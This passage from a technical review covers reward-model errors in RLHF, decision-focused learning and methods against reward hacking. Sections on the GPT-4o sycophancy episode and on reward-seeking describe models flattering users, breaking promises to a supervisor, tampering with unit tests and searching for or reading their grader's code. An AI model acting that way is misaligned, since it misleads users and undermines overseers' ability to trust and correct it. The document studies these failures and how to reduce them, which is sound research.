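The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable responses. OpenAI did not publish the size of the bias.

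Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and a test based on the same ratings as the new reward is unlikely to reveal an error in those ratings.

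OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's system prompt two days later to limit the harm, and began a full rollback on April 28. It then added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models early. OpenAI had said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

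The episode is consistent with a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as ChatGPT users do. It also shows that the harm an error does can depend on the other signals in the reward. The ratings may have been no more biased than before, but they had gained influence on the total score.

### Which errors training amplifies

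Some known errors do not grow under optimization. Agnihotri and Kapoor documented one in the judge mentioned above, a 26-billion-parameter model made by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge outputs the probability that an answer is correct, and they calibrated it on 1,024 labeled answers from other models. They then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the model usually failed. The reward for each answer combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error.

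The judge became overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Yet the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training. Answers did not get longer, and longer wrong answers tended to receive lower rewards. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 74.1%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 75.3%, a difference within the noise.

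Overconfidence alone gives the policy little to exploit, because an error that raises the rewards of all answers to a problem equally cancels out. The judge still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the main harm from its overconfidence was a smaller gap between their rewards. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 from the answer key. The smaller gap would slow learning without reversing it. This also fits Wen and colleagues' finding that calibration hardly predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. The policy might still have found something to exploit in a longer run, or if it had been closer to the judge in size.

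The errors that grew tend to occur in responses that score higher than other responses to the same prompt. Agreement is the clearest example. Best-of-n sampling increased it when agreeing responses scored higher than the others and reduced it when they scored lower. A bias toward agreement on some prompts therefore does not imply that training will make the policy agree more on all prompts.

The starting policy could also already produce these features, or something close to them, such as longer answers, agreement with the user or refusals. Even the empty answers that fooled Zhao and colleagues' judge were ordinary openings without the solution that normally follows. This matches the factor p(1 − p) in the formula for agreement and the product of probability and advantage in policy-gradient training.

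Finally, the same feature earned extra reward on many prompts. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so small updates in the same direction add up, while errors that favor a feature on some prompts and penalize it on others largely cancel. The goblin habit, for example, earned extra reward in about three-quarters of the datasets.

These patterns come from exploits that people noticed. Extra length and odd vocabulary are easy to see, but a subtle factual error that scores well could spread without anyone recording it.

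### Policies that aim at the grader

In each of these cases, the policy can drift toward responses that happen to score well without representing its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested whether a policy can also act on what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking.

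To test whether a model is reward-seeking, researchers change its beliefs and measure the effect on its behavior. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If both copies follow the grader, the model is reward-seeking on that task. The documents make the grader and the leadership disagree because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that the developers wanted the same thing.

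Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They began with harmless coding conventions, such as the choice of quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, whether the conflicting preference came from the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, behavior changed much less between checkpoints. The increase was not uniform, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

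They then planted beliefs about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards task completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the large gap comes mainly from the model becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap also widened between checkpoints in a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained with rewards they could earn by tampering with unit tests. On one coding convention, this training raised the average shift toward the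 grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The experiments also gave the policy its beliefs about the grader, so they show that a policy may act on a grader preference it already knows, but not that it can discover an unknown error. However, on evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples, which suggests that these models look for such information.

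A policy that can infer what its grader will accept can write a response that it would almost never have produced by chance, so the starting policy's probabilities become a poorer guide to which grader errors are safe to ignore. A loss weighted by an early checkpoint's samples could therefore underrate the errors that a later checkpoint exploits. These exploits may also look different on every prompt even when they follow from one general strategy, which makes them harder to catch by looking for a repeated feature such as length.

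## Decision-focused learning: training predictors on the quality of decisions

Operations research uses mathematical optimization to make decisions such as routes, schedules and stock orders. Usually, a model first predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times, and a solver then finds the decision that looks best according to those predictions. This procedure, called predict-then-optimize, has the same two steps as RLHF. Most practitioners train the predictor for accuracy, while decision-focused learning trains it on the quality of the decisions that follow. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and compares eleven methods on seven problems.

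Suppose two routes take 10 and 11 minutes. A predictor that estimates 20 and 25 minutes has a total squared error of 296, but the solver still picks the faster route. A predictor that estimates 10.6 and 10.5 minutes has a total squared error of 0.61, but the solver picks the slower route.

### The decision loss

Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the predicted costs and w a decision, written so that its true cost is c · w. With two routes, w is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Let S be the set of allowed decisions and w\*(ĉ) the one that the solver picks when it is given ĉ. The decision loss is

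ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · w\*(ĉ) − c · w\*(c),

the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth. It is 0 minutes for the first predictor above and 1 minute for the second. In the terms used for reward models, it is the policy regret of an optimizer that always takes the highest-scoring action.

Accurate predictions guarantee good decisions. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves that the decision loss is at most the size of the prediction error times the largest distance between two allowed decisions. But a low decision loss doesn't imply accurate predictions, since even very inaccurate ones can have a decision loss of zero.

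This loss is hard to train on. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters. If the second predictor's estimate for the first route falls from 10.6 to 10.59 minutes, the solver still picks the second route and the loss is still 1. The loss changes only where the two predictions cross, and it jumps there. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

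Larger problems behave in the same way. When costs are linear and the constraints are linear inequalities, the solver can always return one of the finitely many corners of S. The possible cost predictions then divide into regions, one for each corner. Within a region the decision never changes, so the loss is constant. Averaging the loss over many training examples creates more regions, but the average is still constant within each one.

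### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced the staircase with a convex function that never lies below it. Their SPO+ loss is

ℓ_SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ) · w + 2ĉ · w\*(c) − c · w\*(c).

They derived it by first writing the decision loss as the limit, for large α, of

max over w in S of (c − αĉ) · w + αĉ · w\*(ĉ) − c · w\*(c).

A large α rules out every decision except those that are best under ĉ. The expression never increases as α grows, so fixing α at 2 gives an upper bound. The last step replaces ĉ · w\*(ĉ), the lowest predicted cost, with ĉ · w\*(c), the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best. The replacement is at least as large, so the result is still an upper bound.

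With two routes, the formula reduces to max(0, g − 2ĝ), where g is the time the better route actually saves and ĝ is the predicted saving. In the example, g is 1. The predictions of 20 and 25 minutes give ĝ = 5 and a loss of 0, while the predictions of 10.6 and 10.5 give ĝ = −0.1 and a loss of 1.2. In the second case, the gradient with respect to ĉ is 2(w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c)), so a gradient descent step lowers the prediction for the first route and raises the one for the second. The first term can be computed once in advance, but the second requires a new call to the solver for every training example at every step.

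Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the expected decision loss under certain conditions, mainly that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) derives bounds on how much decision loss can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. Ordinary least squares also leads to the best decisions with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor, even when the costs are not symmetric.

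The symmetry condition matters when the stakes are uneven. Suppose the first route saves 9 minutes on one day in four and is 1 minute slower on the others, and nothing known in advance distinguishes the days. The route saves 1.5 minutes on average. Least squares predicts this average and picks the right route. The average SPO+ loss is lowest at a predicted saving of −0.5 minutes, which picks the wrong one. For predictions between −0.5 and 4.5 minutes, a day with 9 minutes at stake pulls on the prediction no harder than a day with 1 minute at stake, so the more common days determine which route is picked. A reward model would face the same kind of skew with a type of response that is usually slightly better but occasionally very harmful.

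### Smoothing the solver

Another approach keeps the decision loss but makes the solver's choice vary gradually with the predictions. Suppose the solver can split traffic between the two routes, and its objective includes a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared shares. The best share for the first route is then 1/2 + ĝ/(2γ), cut off at 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the predictions of 10.6 and 10.5 minutes send 45% of traffic down the first route, and a slightly larger ĝ would send more. A larger γ provides a gradient over a wider range of predictions, but it also makes the smoothed decisions differ more from the real solver's.

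Most smoothed problems have no such formula for the solution. The gradient instead comes from differentiating the equations that any optimum must satisfy, which shows how the solution changes with the predictions. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) trained forecasting models this way. On scheduling electricity generation to meet predicted demand, the method performed 38.6% better than a highly optimized algorithm for the real-world problem. It also outperformed ordinary maximum-likelihood training except when the likelihood model described the data perfectly. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) extended the approach to combinatorial problems, where the decision is a discrete choice such as a matching. The extended method often made better decisions even though its predictions were less accurate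 by standard measures.

The KL penalty in RLHF already smooths the solver, because it makes the optimal policy change gradually with the reward scores. The regret therefore has a usable gradient for any penalty weight β above zero, though the gradient can become tiny once the policy concentrates on a few responses. The lack of a useful gradient, which shaped much of the work in operations research, is thus a less serious problem for reward models.

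Adding random noise to the predictions has a similar smoothing effect. If the noise in the predicted saving is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the second predictor leads to choosing the first route in 46% of draws, and this percentage changes smoothly with the prediction.

Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, found a different way to get a slope. Let z(ĉ) be the lowest predicted cost. If the predictions move a very small step h in the direction of the true costs, z changes by h times c · w\*(ĉ), which is the true cost of the chosen decision. The quantity to be minimized is thus itself a slope of z, and a finite difference can approximate it, for example

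(z(ĉ + hc) − z(ĉ)) / h.

For the second predictor and h = 0.2, this gives (12.6 − 10.5)/0.2 = 10.5 minutes, halfway between the true travel times of the two routes. The value now falls as the predicted saving increases, but only for predictions close enough to a tie. Gupta and Huang prove that the approximation error vanishes as the sample grows, so training leads to the best policy that the class of predictors allows, even if the class is misspecified. No earlier surrogate loss had this guarantee. In their numerical tests on misspecified models, the new losses substantially outperformed existing ones.

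Score-function estimates avoid differentiating the solver at all. The predictor outputs a distribution p(ĉ|x) over costs given the features x. One draws ĉ from it, carries out the solver's decision and records the resulting cost, and the gradient estimate is

(observed cost) · (gradient of log p(ĉ|x)).

Predictions that led to low costs become more likely relative to the others. Policy-gradient methods in RLHF use the same identity. The estimate is correct on average and treats the solver as a black box, but it can be very noisy.

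Even with these remedies, gradients of decision losses can be small and erratic. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) combines them with the gradient of an ordinary prediction loss. Updates start in the direction halfway between the two gradients and shift toward the decision gradient as training proceeds, so the predictor first learns roughly what the costs are and then refines the decisions.

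### Where decision-focused training wins

The main case for decision-focused learning is misspecification, because a decision loss directs the unavoidable errors to places where they change no decision.

Suppose the second route takes 16x⁴ − 1 minutes longer than the first, where x measures congestion and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The second route is faster when x is below 0.5. If the predictor must be a straight line, least squares with unlimited data gives 12.8x − 4.2, which crosses zero at about 0.33, so the solver picks the slower route on 17% of trips. The line 12.8x − 6.4 has about twice the mean squared error, 9.4 instead of 4.6, but it crosses zero at 0.5, so the solver always picks the faster route. The least-squares line is less useful here because it is fitted largely to the steep rise at high congestion, where the choice is obvious. Liu reaches the related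 conclusion that data collection should concentrate on conditions where the decision is close.

Elmachtoub and Grigas varied the degree of misspecification in a simulation. The task was to find the cheapest path across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 edges, using five features to predict the edge costs. The true costs were polynomials of degree 1 to 8 in the features, while the predictors trained with SPO+ and least squares were linear. They ran 50 simulations for each setting:

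- At degrees 1 and 2, the two losses gave similar decisions, and least squares was slightly better when the costs were noisy.
- At higher degrees, SPO+ generally gave the best decisions, and its advantage grew with the degree.
- With 5,000 training examples, random forests, a flexible method trained only for accuracy, did about as well as SPO+ at high degrees. With 100 examples they were almost always the worst method.

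The pattern was similar in a portfolio-selection task, but SPO+ was clearly better only when the misspecification was more severe. The last result in the list is the most relevant to reward models. With enough data, using a more flexible predictor was an alternative to using a better loss.

### Where ordinary estimation wins

If the class of predictors contains the true model, training for accuracy can lead to better decisions than training directly on the decision loss. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves this for problems with linear costs, using least squares as the accuracy-based method.

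Their simplest example has one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The decision is a number z from −1 to 1, and its loss is Yz, where Y equals x plus noise with variance σ². The best decision is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The predictor has the form x − θ, so the correct θ is 0. A wrong θ causes mistakes only when x is between 0 and θ, and the average regret is θ²/2. The least-squares estimate of θ has variance σ²/n after n examples, so its expected regret is σ²/(2n).

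Direct minimization of the decision loss learns more slowly than least squares because it uses only the decisions that each θ implies, while least squares also uses the sizes of the costs. Two values of θ that lie between the same two neighboring observations of x lead to identical decisions on the data, so they have the same decision loss. In simulations with up to 2,048 examples, regret fell in proportion to n^(−1.02) for least squares and n^(−0.67) for direct minimization.

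The general theorem depends on how often the best decision is nearly tied with another. Suppose the chance that the best decision leads by less than δ shrinks in proportion to δ^α. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds on regret are then proportional to

- n^(−(1+α)/2) for least squares, and
- n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for direct minimization.

With α = 1, as in the example, the rates are 1/n and n^(−2/3). At 1,000 examples, they differ by a factor of 10, ignoring constants. If near-ties may be arbitrarily common (α = 0), both rates are 1/√n. No method that assumes only that the class of decision rules is correct can improve on the bound for direct minimization.

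Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, obtained a similar result for smooth, nonlinear costs. When the model is correct and the sample is large, maximum-likelihood estimation is no more likely than decision-focused estimation to exceed any given level of regret. This is because regret near the optimum is approximately quadratic in the parameter error, and maximum likelihood estimates parameters as precisely as possible in large samples. When the model is wrong, the ordering reverses and decision-focused estimation does better.

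This leaves open what happens when a model is only slightly wrong, as most useful models are. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) measure misspecification partly by δ, which is how much worse decisions would be with maximum likelihood, even given unlimited data, than with the best parameters for the decision. Their finite-sample results favor decision-focused estimation when δ is large and can favor maximum likelihood when the model is nearly correct.

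Whether decision-focused estimation does better than maximum likelihood can depend on the amount of data. As a rough model, suppose that with n training examples, the expected regret beyond what the best parameters would incur is δ + a/n for maximum likelihood and b/n for decision-focused estimation, with b larger than a. Decision-focused estimation is then better once n exceeds (b − a)/δ. With a = 1 and b = 3, that threshold is 200 examples if δ = 0.01 and 20,000 if δ = 0.0001. More data therefore strengthens the case for a decision loss if the model class stays fixed, and a richer model class weakens it.

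Hu and colleagues tested this tradeoff on another shortest-path problem with 40 edges, using SPO+ because direct minimization was computationally infeasible. With a correctly specified linear model, least squares made better decisions. With a misspecified one, SPO+ was better, but its regret was still high. With a flexible kernel model, least squares was again better, and its regret was only slightly above that of the correctly specified model.

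A reward model is a large neural network, so it seems closer to the flexible model than to the straight line. But these comparisons assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases to be decided, and that each example includes how good every possible decision would have been. Optimization in RLHF shifts toward responses on which the reward model has little data, and even a network flexible enough to represent the true reward can be badly wrong there. The results are therefore evidence against using a decision loss to learn more from the same data when the model is well specified, but they do not show whether it would help when the optimized responses differ from the labelled data.

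### Value-aware models and objective mismatch

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning reached the same idea. In this setting, an agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions and uses the model to plan. The usual loss trains the model to predict the next state accurately, including details that don't affect the plan.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning in 2017. Let V(s′) be the value of a state s′, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there. Their loss penalizes a model P̂ for the error

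|sum over s′ of (P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a)) · V(s′)|,

where P gives the true probabilities of the next state after action a in state s. Because V is unknown during training, they take the worst case over a set of candidate value functions.

Suppose three possible next states have values 5, 5 and 0 and true probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A model that predicts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 misplaces 40% of the probability, but its value error is 0 because the error is only between two equally good states. A model that predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 misplaces only 10%, but its value error is 0.5 because it moves that probability from a state worth 5 to one worth 0.

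In 2020, Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver generalized this as value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if an agent gets the same result when it uses either model to update its value estimates. When the set is small, many models qualify, including simple ones that ignore most of the environment. As the set grows, fewer models qualify, until only exact ones remain. A model trained for a narrow set of decisions may therefore fail when the agent's policy or goals change. A later section discusses this risk for reward models.

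Lambert, Amos, Yadan and Calandra named the underlying problem "objective mismatch" in 2020. They found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step does not always correlate with how well an agent performs when it plans with the model. As an initial remedy, they reweighted the model's training data. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra applied the diagnosis to RLHF. They wrote that developers treat reward model training, policy training and final evaluation as if they had a common goal, although the reward model is trained to agree with human preferences, the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score, and the evaluation measures something else. They attributed problems such as unnecessary refusals and a uniform style partly to the gaps between these objectives. The paper reviews possible solutions but does not test a decision-focused loss.

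Wang, Shah and colleagues extended decision-focused learning to sequential problems in *Learning MDPs from Features* (2021). A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment mathematically by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Their model predicts missing rewards or transition probabilities from features of the environment. They then use reinforcement learning to train a policy in the predicted environment, and estimate its quality from trajectories recorded in the real one. To train the predictor, they differentiate this estimate through the conditions that an optimal policy satisfies.

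This calculation involves a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every policy parameter, so a policy with a billion parameters would have a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. Wang, Shah and colleagues estimated the derivatives from samples and used a low-rank approximation, which stores much less information. In three problems with missing parameters, their method generalized better to new environments than training for predictive accuracy did. The policies were small networks, so the results do not show that the approximation would work for a language model.

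### What is different about reward models

In most of this research, the training data include the true costs, so researchers can calculate the regret of any decision. The SPO+ formula contains w\*(c), the best decision under those costs. For a reward model, the corresponding quantity is the true reward of every possible response to a prompt, which nobody observes. A human comparison shows only which of two responses a person preferred, not by how much.

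Tan and Frazier (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*, studied a case that is closer to this, in which the data show only the reward of the action taken. They mention the fine-tuning of language models as an example. For two actions, regret arises only when the predictor orders them wrongly, and it equals the true gap between their rewards. Their loss is a smooth version of this:

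|true gap| / (1 + exp(k · s · predicted gap)),

where s is 1 or −1 according to which action is really better and k sets the sharpness. When the data contain only one action for a given situation, they pair it with the most similar situation in which someone took the other action. Training on this loss led to better decisions than mean squared error on a healthcare benchmark and on news recommendations from Yahoo.

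Both this loss and the Bradley-Terry loss depend on the gap between two scores, but they weight pairs differently. Tan and Frazier's loss multiplies each pair's term by the true gap, so a mistake between two nearly equal responses hardly counts. It also levels off when a pair is badly misordered. With k = 1, a pair whose scores are misordered by 5 points has a gradient about 38 times smaller than a pair with tied scores and the same true gap. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the misordered pair's gradient would be about twice as large as the tied pair's. The levelling off limits the influence of mislabelled pairs, but it also makes large errors slow to correct. Applying Tan and Frazier's loss to human preferences would require ratings of how much better one response is than another. The loss would also have to handle far more than two actions, which Tan and Frazier expect to be possible but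 do not test.

*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the current policy to collect training data. After each decision, the system observes only that decision's cost, much as a chatbot's developer might get a rating only for the response a user saw. The update combines a score-function estimate, which uses the observed cost directly, with a decision-focused gradient based on a separate estimate of all the costs. The score-function estimate is correct on average but noisy, while the decision-focused gradient is less noisy but biased until the cost estimate becomes accurate. On four problems, including shortest paths and energy scheduling, the combination had lower average regret than standard contextual-bandit methods, which learn from the outcomes of their choices. It also beat linear Thompson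 sampling, a strong method of that kind, on three of the four.

The separate cost estimate is an ordinary least-squares predictor, so the method still depends on accurate estimation. The method's theoretical guarantee also assumes that this predictor can represent the true average costs and that the policy's decisions are varied enough to reveal them. The second assumption would fail for a policy that stays close to one kind of response.

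The decision in RLHF also differs from the one in the routing examples. There, the solver handles each trip separately, so an error about one trip affects only that trip. An RLHF policy is a single network that answers every prompt, so rewarding a habit on some prompts can spread it to others, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. RLHF also stops early, at a policy that depends on the starting point and the training settings, whereas the solver in operations research usually finds the exact optimum. Finally, doubling every reward makes the optimization stronger, while doubling every predicted travel time leaves the chosen route unchanged.

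The largest practical difference is how much computation it takes to solve the decision problem. Finding a path across a small grid takes a fraction of a second, so a predictor can be trained with hundreds of thousands of calls to the solver. For a reward model, each exact solution would require a complete RLHF run.

Even in operations research, repeated solving is often the bottleneck. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) introduces a method that needs fewer solver calls for problems such as matching, where the solver picks one option from each of several groups and the groups share limited resources. Solving such a problem also yields a shadow price for each resource. The method calls the solver only occasionally to update these prices. Between calls, it subtracts them from the predicted values and replaces the solver with a softmax,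 which gives each option a probability that rises exponentially with its adjusted value. On two kinds of problem, the method matched or exceeded the decision quality of leading methods with far fewer solver calls and much less training time.

The softmax has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum, which suggests that reward-model training could save computation in a similar way. For a fixed set of sampled responses, the optimal probabilities can be calculated directly from the scores, without a training run. The set would have to be refreshed as the policy changes, because unsampled responses cannot affect the calculation.

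## Weighting and choosing comparisons by what the policy produces

The simplest way to make reward-model training depend on the policy is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change how much each comparison counts. When errors are small, regret depends on how well the reward model scores pairs of responses from the optimized policy, but the labeled pairs usually come from an earlier policy. Developers can give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses or collect new comparisons of those responses.

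### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights the old comparisons. Its argument starts from misspecification. Suppose summaries improve with length up to 40 words and get worse beyond that, but the reward model can only learn one fixed value per word. If nearly all the labeled summaries have fewer than 40 words, the fitted value is positive. The policy then learns to write longer summaries, and once they pass 40 words, the best fixed value is negative. Adding more comparisons of short summaries would not correct this, because the fitted value would stay positive.

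The usual estimate is statistically inconsistent for the new policy. As the data grow, it converges to the best reward model for the old responses, which generally differs from the best one for the new responses. A reward model flexible enough to represent the true reward would not have this problem.

The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each comparison's loss by how much more likely the pair is now than when it was sampled:

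w = π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) / (π₀(y_w|x) · π₀(y_l|x)).

Here π₀ is the policy that generated the labeled responses and π is the current one. The chance that a labeler prefers y_w to y_l depends only on the two responses, so it cancels out of the ratio. With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives the best reward model for the current policy's responses. For finite data, Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that equals the ordinary bound multiplied by the largest possible weight.

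The weights are out of date after every policy update, and retraining the reward model each time would take too much computation. The practical method therefore works in stages:

1. Train the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage all the weights are 1.
2. Train the policy on this reward model for 100,000 sampled responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that started the stage.
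3. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which PPO uses to predict average rewards, and return to step 1.

The method needs no new responses or labels. In one comparison, three stages took 653 minutes and ordinary PPO took 549.

The researchers tested it in gold-model experiments on Reddit summaries and short chatbot tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled about 278,000 pairs for each policy and judged the trained policies' responses against reference responses.

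| Task | Policy | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as labeler and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

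### How much the weights contribute

The method clearly improved the policies, but the importance weights may have contributed little. Raw weights are nearly unusable for text because each is the product of the ratios for every token in two responses. If the logarithm of the weight were normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 3, a few pairs would dominate, and 278,000 weighted comparisons would carry about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones.

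Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e²⁰⁰ times as likely then gets a weight of about 1.22. The main experiments flattened them further by comparing the current policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy. If ρ is the raw ratio, the weight becomes

(ρ / (0.9 + 0.1ρ))^0.001,

which can never exceed 1.002. A pair that has become e²⁰⁰ times *less* likely gets 0.82. The reward model therefore trained on nearly the original loss, with slightly less weight on pairs that the policy had moved away from. The consistency argument does not apply to such weights.

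Win rates also did not clearly depend on the strength of the weighting. With two stages, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The researchers describe an exponent of 0.001 as roughly a geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For responses of 106 tokens, a geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009, which is close to 0.01, the exponent that gave the same win rate as 0.001.

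Most of the gain came from a different part of the method. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on summaries with some of the changes left out, using one run for each version:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimizer and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference to the latest policy gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points without any change to the reward model. The other 4.2 points could come from the weights, from combining the resets with the moving reference, or from variation between runs.

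They could also come from using several reward models. By the closed-form solution, training to the optimum in three stages on reward models r₁, r₂ and r₃ gives a policy proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β).

This is the policy that would result from optimizing the average of the three models with a penalty of β/3. If retraining changes some of a reward model's errors at random, averaging reduces those errors whether or not the weights are right. Testing the weights would require retraining the reward model at each stage with equal weights and keeping everything else the same, but the ablations did not include this version.

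The best evidence for importance weighting itself comes from a toy problem in the same paper. The policy chose points in a plane, the reward model was a network with four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. Ordinary training improved the policy and then stalled, while three stages of weighted training brought it close to the optimum. The argument thus holds when the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward and the weights are manageable, but the language-model experiments barely tested it.

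### Reference resets and flat regions

Members of the same group later studied the moving KL reference on its own. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a reference reset. They kept a single reward model, trained with the ordinary loss, and tuned the KL penalty separately for training with and without resets. The gold model's win rates on summaries were:

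| Policy | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For both Pythia models, resets alone reached higher win rates than the full correction had in the earlier paper. This shows that gains of this size are possible without reweighting, but not that reweighting is harmful, because the optimizers and training lengths differed. The 68.5% win rate for Pythia 2.8B with a fixed reference suggests that the 47.3% baseline in the earlier paper was weak.

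Resets loosen the KL penalty, since two stages of training on the same reward model have the same optimum as a single stage with half the penalty. The looser penalty cannot fully explain why resets help, because neither a weaker penalty nor one that shrank on a matching schedule worked as well.

The 2026 paper's explanation is that long training between resets moves the policy into flat regions, where small changes to its parameters hardly change the average score. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a sharp peak in the score is probably an error. Suppose that a share P of the policy's response pairs are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their scores differ by more than 3. The paper proves that the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

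2 · (σ(3) − σ(0.5))² · P ≈ 0.22 · P.

The link between flat parameters and fewer such pairs depends on further assumptions, including a policy that outputs normally distributed points instead of text. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient, the sharpness of the policy's position and the reward model's loss on new samples all fell in the later part of each stage.

The researchers then penalized sharpness directly by subtracting γ · ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where ∇J is the gradient of the average score with respect to the policy's parameters. They estimated the extra term by computing the gradient again at slightly shifted parameters. On a chatbot task judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a win rate of 59.2% with this gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with reference resets and 44.2% with none of these. On school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter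 model was graded by a judge of the same size. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization.

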